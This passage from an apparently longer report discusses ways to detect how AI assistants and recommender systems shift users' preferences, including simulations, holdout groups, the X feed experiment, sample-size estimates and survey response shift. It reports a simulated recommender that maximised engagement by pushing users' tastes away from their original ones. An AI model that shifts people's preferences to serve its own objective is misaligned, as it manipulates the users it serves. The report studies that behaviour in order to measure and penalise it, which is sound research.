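Because preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest that researchers could compare people's choices. For example, researchers could offer the same two jobs to people who had used the assistant and people who had not. Choices are easier to measure, but a person whose goals haven't changed may still pick the better-paid job because of a new belief about the housing market.

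### Estimating a shift before release

Ideally, a company would know before releasing a new system how it will change people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from records companies already keep of the items each person saw and the one they chose.

They train a model to infer a person's current tastes from this history, so that the inferred tastes explain the next choice. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and they assume that people are more likely to pick an item the better it suits them, with some randomness. To simulate a new recommender, they use the model to predict what the person would pick from the new recommender's list, add that pick to the history, infer the person's tastes again and repeat.

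Carroll and colleagues judge where people's tastes end up by comparing them with two reference paths that they consider fairly safe. On the first, people keep the tastes they started with. On the second, they develop the tastes they would have had if the recommender had shown them items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. A recommender scores badly if people come to love items they would have disliked on these paths. The penalised version of training rewards a recommender for suiting people's tastes at the time and also their tastes on both reference paths.

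Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, because nobody knows real people's tastes well enough to check the estimates. They made people with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving others towards those tastes. The table gives the total engagement scores of three recommenders, judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random items |
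|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving people's tastes far from where they started. The short-term one also moved their tastes, but less. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

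A real company would have to train and check its recommender using the estimated tastes. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised one's estimated combined score was 7.17, compared with a true score of 3.36. The method could therefore identify the worse system, but it understated how bad that system was.

These results come from a simulation designed to reward shifting people's preferences, and the "tastes" in it are closer to momentary likes than to life goals. Assistants also have no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, because an assistant that replied at random would be useless.

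### Repeated surveys and holdout groups

The simplest way to detect drift in real people is to ask the same group the same questions for months or years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists established questionnaires that could track values, well-being, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. Surveys alone can reveal drift but not its cause. They can also miss short-lived effects. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in values straight after a conversation, but it had almost disappeared one task later. A survey every three months would miss this shift even if it happened daily.

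A holdout group supplies the missing comparison. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep some users out of all of them to measure the combined long-term effect. This method is well suited to detecting gradual influence, because a hundred small changes to an assistant might each look harmless when tested separately.

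Companies have also developed ways to detect what users learn from a product. *Focus on the Long-Term* describes experiments on Google search in which people became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen before. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) discusses measuring such changes in a "post-period", when two groups that have seen different ads for months both see the same ones. If one group still clicks less, the difference comes from what its members learned earlier.

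This method gives an answer only when the experiment ends, so Google added another group that also gets the new ads, but whose members change at random every day. Because nobody in that group sees the new ads for long, comparing it with the long-term group shows learning as it happens.

A provider could use the same design to test the effect of an assistant's memory. It might give half of a group an assistant with memory and the other half one without for six months, then give everyone the same version and compare what they ask for. It would still need to ask people about their goals, because someone who stops clicking on ads may want the same things as before but expect the ads to be poor.

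Holdout groups have other weaknesses. Their members can use a rival's assistant or take advice from friends who use one. If the assistant harms some people and they stop using it, a comparison of active users will leave them out.

### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, people on X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a feed selected by an algorithm and one that showed posts from accounts they followed in chronological order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. X was not involved in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

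Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test separately what happened when people started using the algorithm and when they stopped. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties.

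A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off might have concluded that it had no political influence. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram used that design during the 2020 American election and found no effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after the algorithm was gone. Even in a purely chronological feed, people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. But the two groups of users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have cared more about controlling what they saw.

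The result matters for withdrawal tests, which take a system away to see whether people's old preferences return. If they do, the change probably depended on continued use, as when law schools stopped funding graduates' jobs once those jobs earned less credit in the ranking. If the old preferences don't return, either the system never changed anyone or the change has lasted. An assistant can have lasting effects on a person's life, much as the algorithm left new accounts in people's feeds. The music teacher may have resigned and lost touch with his colleagues by the time a researcher takes the assistant away. To interpret his answers, the researcher would need to know what he wanted before he first used the assistant.

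### Conversation records and shared language

Providers have the most detailed evidence of what people ask assistants for. AI models can summarise the conversations to protect privacy, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, but detecting drift requires linking each person's conversations over time.

In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but ten mentions over ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. Linking a person's conversations would help show the difference, but it would also produce a far more revealing record of that person. A provider might limit this privacy risk by calculating changes for each account automatically and releasing only the results for large groups.

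Even linked records can't show what would have happened without the assistant, unless the provider has randomly varied how the assistant behaves. They also leave out most of a person's life. If the teacher stops mentioning the choir, he may have lost interest or may just discuss it with someone else. Li and colleagues add that a person's next request may partly reflect the assistant's last reply, so repeated requests are weak evidence of an independent preference. Outside researchers can ask volunteers to donate their conversations, but people who agree may not be typical.

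Researchers can look for signs of drift in public writing without access to anyone's account. Rahman and colleagues cite research which found that stories written with AI-generated ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. They also cite evidence that AI assistance shifted non-Western writers' style towards Western conventions. If a country's articles, speeches and forum posts became more alike as assistants spread, that could be an early sign of converging values.

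Converging language would be an ambiguous sign, because people can adopt an assistant's phrases without adopting its priorities, and the assistant may have written some of the text. Values also change between generations for other reasons, such as economic security. And values can converge without language doing so, as when Rahman and colleagues' participants shifted in the same direction but their written advice did not become detectably more alike.

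### How many people a study needs

Small shifts require large studies. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.4, which is about as large as the shift straight after the values conversations, needs about 98 people in each group. A difference of 0.1 needs about 1,570.

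Surveying people before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. If their scores at the start correlate at 0.7 with their scores at the end, the starting scores account for about half of the variation in the final scores (0.7² = 0.49). Researchers who adjust for the starting scores need 51 per cent as many people, or about 800 in each group. If a fifth of participants drop out, as happened in the X study, they must recruit 1,000 per group.

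By the same formula, detecting the X study's effect of 0.12 required about 1,090 people in each group, but the two groups compared had 626 and 580. Adjusting for participants' earlier characteristics probably made up much of the shortfall, but the estimate is still imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

An assistant that strongly affected a few people would be especially hard to detect this way. If it shifted one user in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and didn't affect the rest, the average shift would be 0.05. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people in each group, or half as many if the study also had good starting scores for each person.

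### When the scale changes its meaning

A larger study won't help if people come to understand the questions differently. Suppose the teacher rates his ambition 6 out of 10 in January and again in December. After a year of talk about promotion, he may be comparing himself with senior actuaries instead of other teachers, so his ambition could have grown considerably without changing the score.

Health researchers call this problem response shift, and have studied it mainly in patients who rate their own quality of life. It takes three forms. In recalibration, people change what they mean by a given score, as the teacher did. In reprioritisation, they change how much weight they give to different parts of what they are rating. In reconceptualisation, they redefine what they are rating, for example by no longer counting friendship as part of success.

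*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that had looked for response shift. Of these, 130 found some, but only 16.3 per cent of the 4,868 individual effects tested showed it. Median recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Recalibration of that size could easily hide or imitate a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in people's values.

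The most common check is the "then-test", used in 41 of the 107 articles reviewed in *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*. Patients rate their health before and after treatment, and in the second survey they also rate how they were before. Suppose a patient rates her tiredness 5 both before and after chemotherapy, but now says that her earlier tiredness was only a 2. On her new scale, her tiredness has risen by three points. The test relies on memory, which may be unreliable. A teacher asked how much he used to care about pay may misremember, or exaggerate the change because he likes to think he has grown up.

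The next most common method uses a statistical model to check whether the answers to different questions are still related in the same way. If wanting respect was correlated with high ambition in January but not in December, "ambition" has probably come to mean something else. Researchers can also ask people to rate the same fictional case both times. The teacher might read about a man who earns little and runs a school choir, and rate how good that man's life is. A fall from 8 to 5 would suggest that the teacher's values had changed, though he might also have started giving lower ratings in general.

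Sébille, Lix and colleagues compared 11 methods in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021) and found that none was best. They also define reprioritisation as a change in a person's values. A health researcher may treat that change as a distortion and correct for it, but the same correction could remove what a study of preference drift is trying to detect. A randomised comparison group helps when both groups' scales change in the same way, but an assistant that constantly talks about success may change what the word means to its users and not to the comparison group.

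### People who train their feeds

Behaviour can mislead researchers too, because people adapt it to what they think a system is recording. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose songs at random for everyone, but the researchers told some people that it would learn mainly from their likes and dislikes, and others that it would learn mainly from how long they listened.

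People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the player on their tastes.

Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they enjoyed to avoid getting too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. Like the video creators who guessed at YouTube's formula, these people changed their behavior but not their preferences. A company that saw likes double after an announcement about its algorithm could easily mistake this for a change in taste.

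Strategic users are also a problem for the method Carroll and colleagues propose, because it assumes a known relationship between people's current tastes and their choices. The method worked fairly well under one wrong assumption about choices, but Cen and colleagues show that the relationship can change whenever people's beliefs about the system change. People may also act strategically with assistants, for instance by not mentioning a divorce to keep the assistant from bringing it up in every later conversation. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about preferences outside the product and promising that the answers will not affect it.

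### When almost everyone uses AI

Comparing people who use AI assistants with people who don't will become harder as fewer people go without AI. The X study had a version of this problem, because the minority who avoided the algorithmic feed had chosen to. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. The last people to avoid AI assistants may be even more unusual. Assistants will also have influenced the articles they read and the colleagues they work with.

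The X result suggests that paying regular users to stop would not make them like people who had never started. Providers could keep a random group of users on an older version, which would at least show the effects of later changes. They could also release major features, such as memory, to randomly chosen towns or schools first. Friends and classmates would then mostly get a feature at the same time, so it would indirectly affect fewer people in the comparison group. Researchers could also survey teenagers before they begin using assistants regularly. All of these designs need measurements from before the change, which can't be collected afterwards.

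### Signs that an institution's goals have changed

Researchers may be able to tell what a newspaper or university is trying to achieve from its records, since they can't give it a values questionnaire. The cases in earlier sections suggest four places to look, though nobody has tested them as a set.

| Where to look | Points to a new tactic | Points to a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work that the ranking does not cover | It keeps its old style | It takes on the ranked style |
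| Budgets after a reward shrinks | Money moves back | Spending continues at a real cost |
| Hiring and promotion | Criteria follow each change in the formula | Committees keep using the measure after it stops paying |
| Prizes and decisions that bring no rank | People judge by the older standard | People judge by the score |

Print headlines are the clearest example of work that a ranking did not cover. Comparing print and online versions again could help show whether newspapers are changing how they write to suit AI-written answers. If articles that only print subscribers see also began to sound more certain and use more statistics, the style would have spread beyond the online articles where it is rewarded.

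Budgets are most useful when a rule changes, as the fall in school-funded jobs for law graduates showed. They can mislead when money is hard to move, so researchers should look first at spending that an institution can change within a year.

Written hiring criteria show only what an institution says it wants. Hiding journal titles from some members of a hiring committee, as suggested earlier, would reveal more about what the institution actually wants, and newsrooms could do the same with applicants' traffic figures. Researchers should also record who has joined and left, to check for selection.

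Decisions that don't improve an institution's ranking are the hardest to find and probably the most revealing. For example, the Courier's annual prize earns the paper no money and doesn't raise it in Google's results. An outsider could check a list of past winners to see whether the judges had begun to favour the most-read stories, without asking anyone at the paper what they value.
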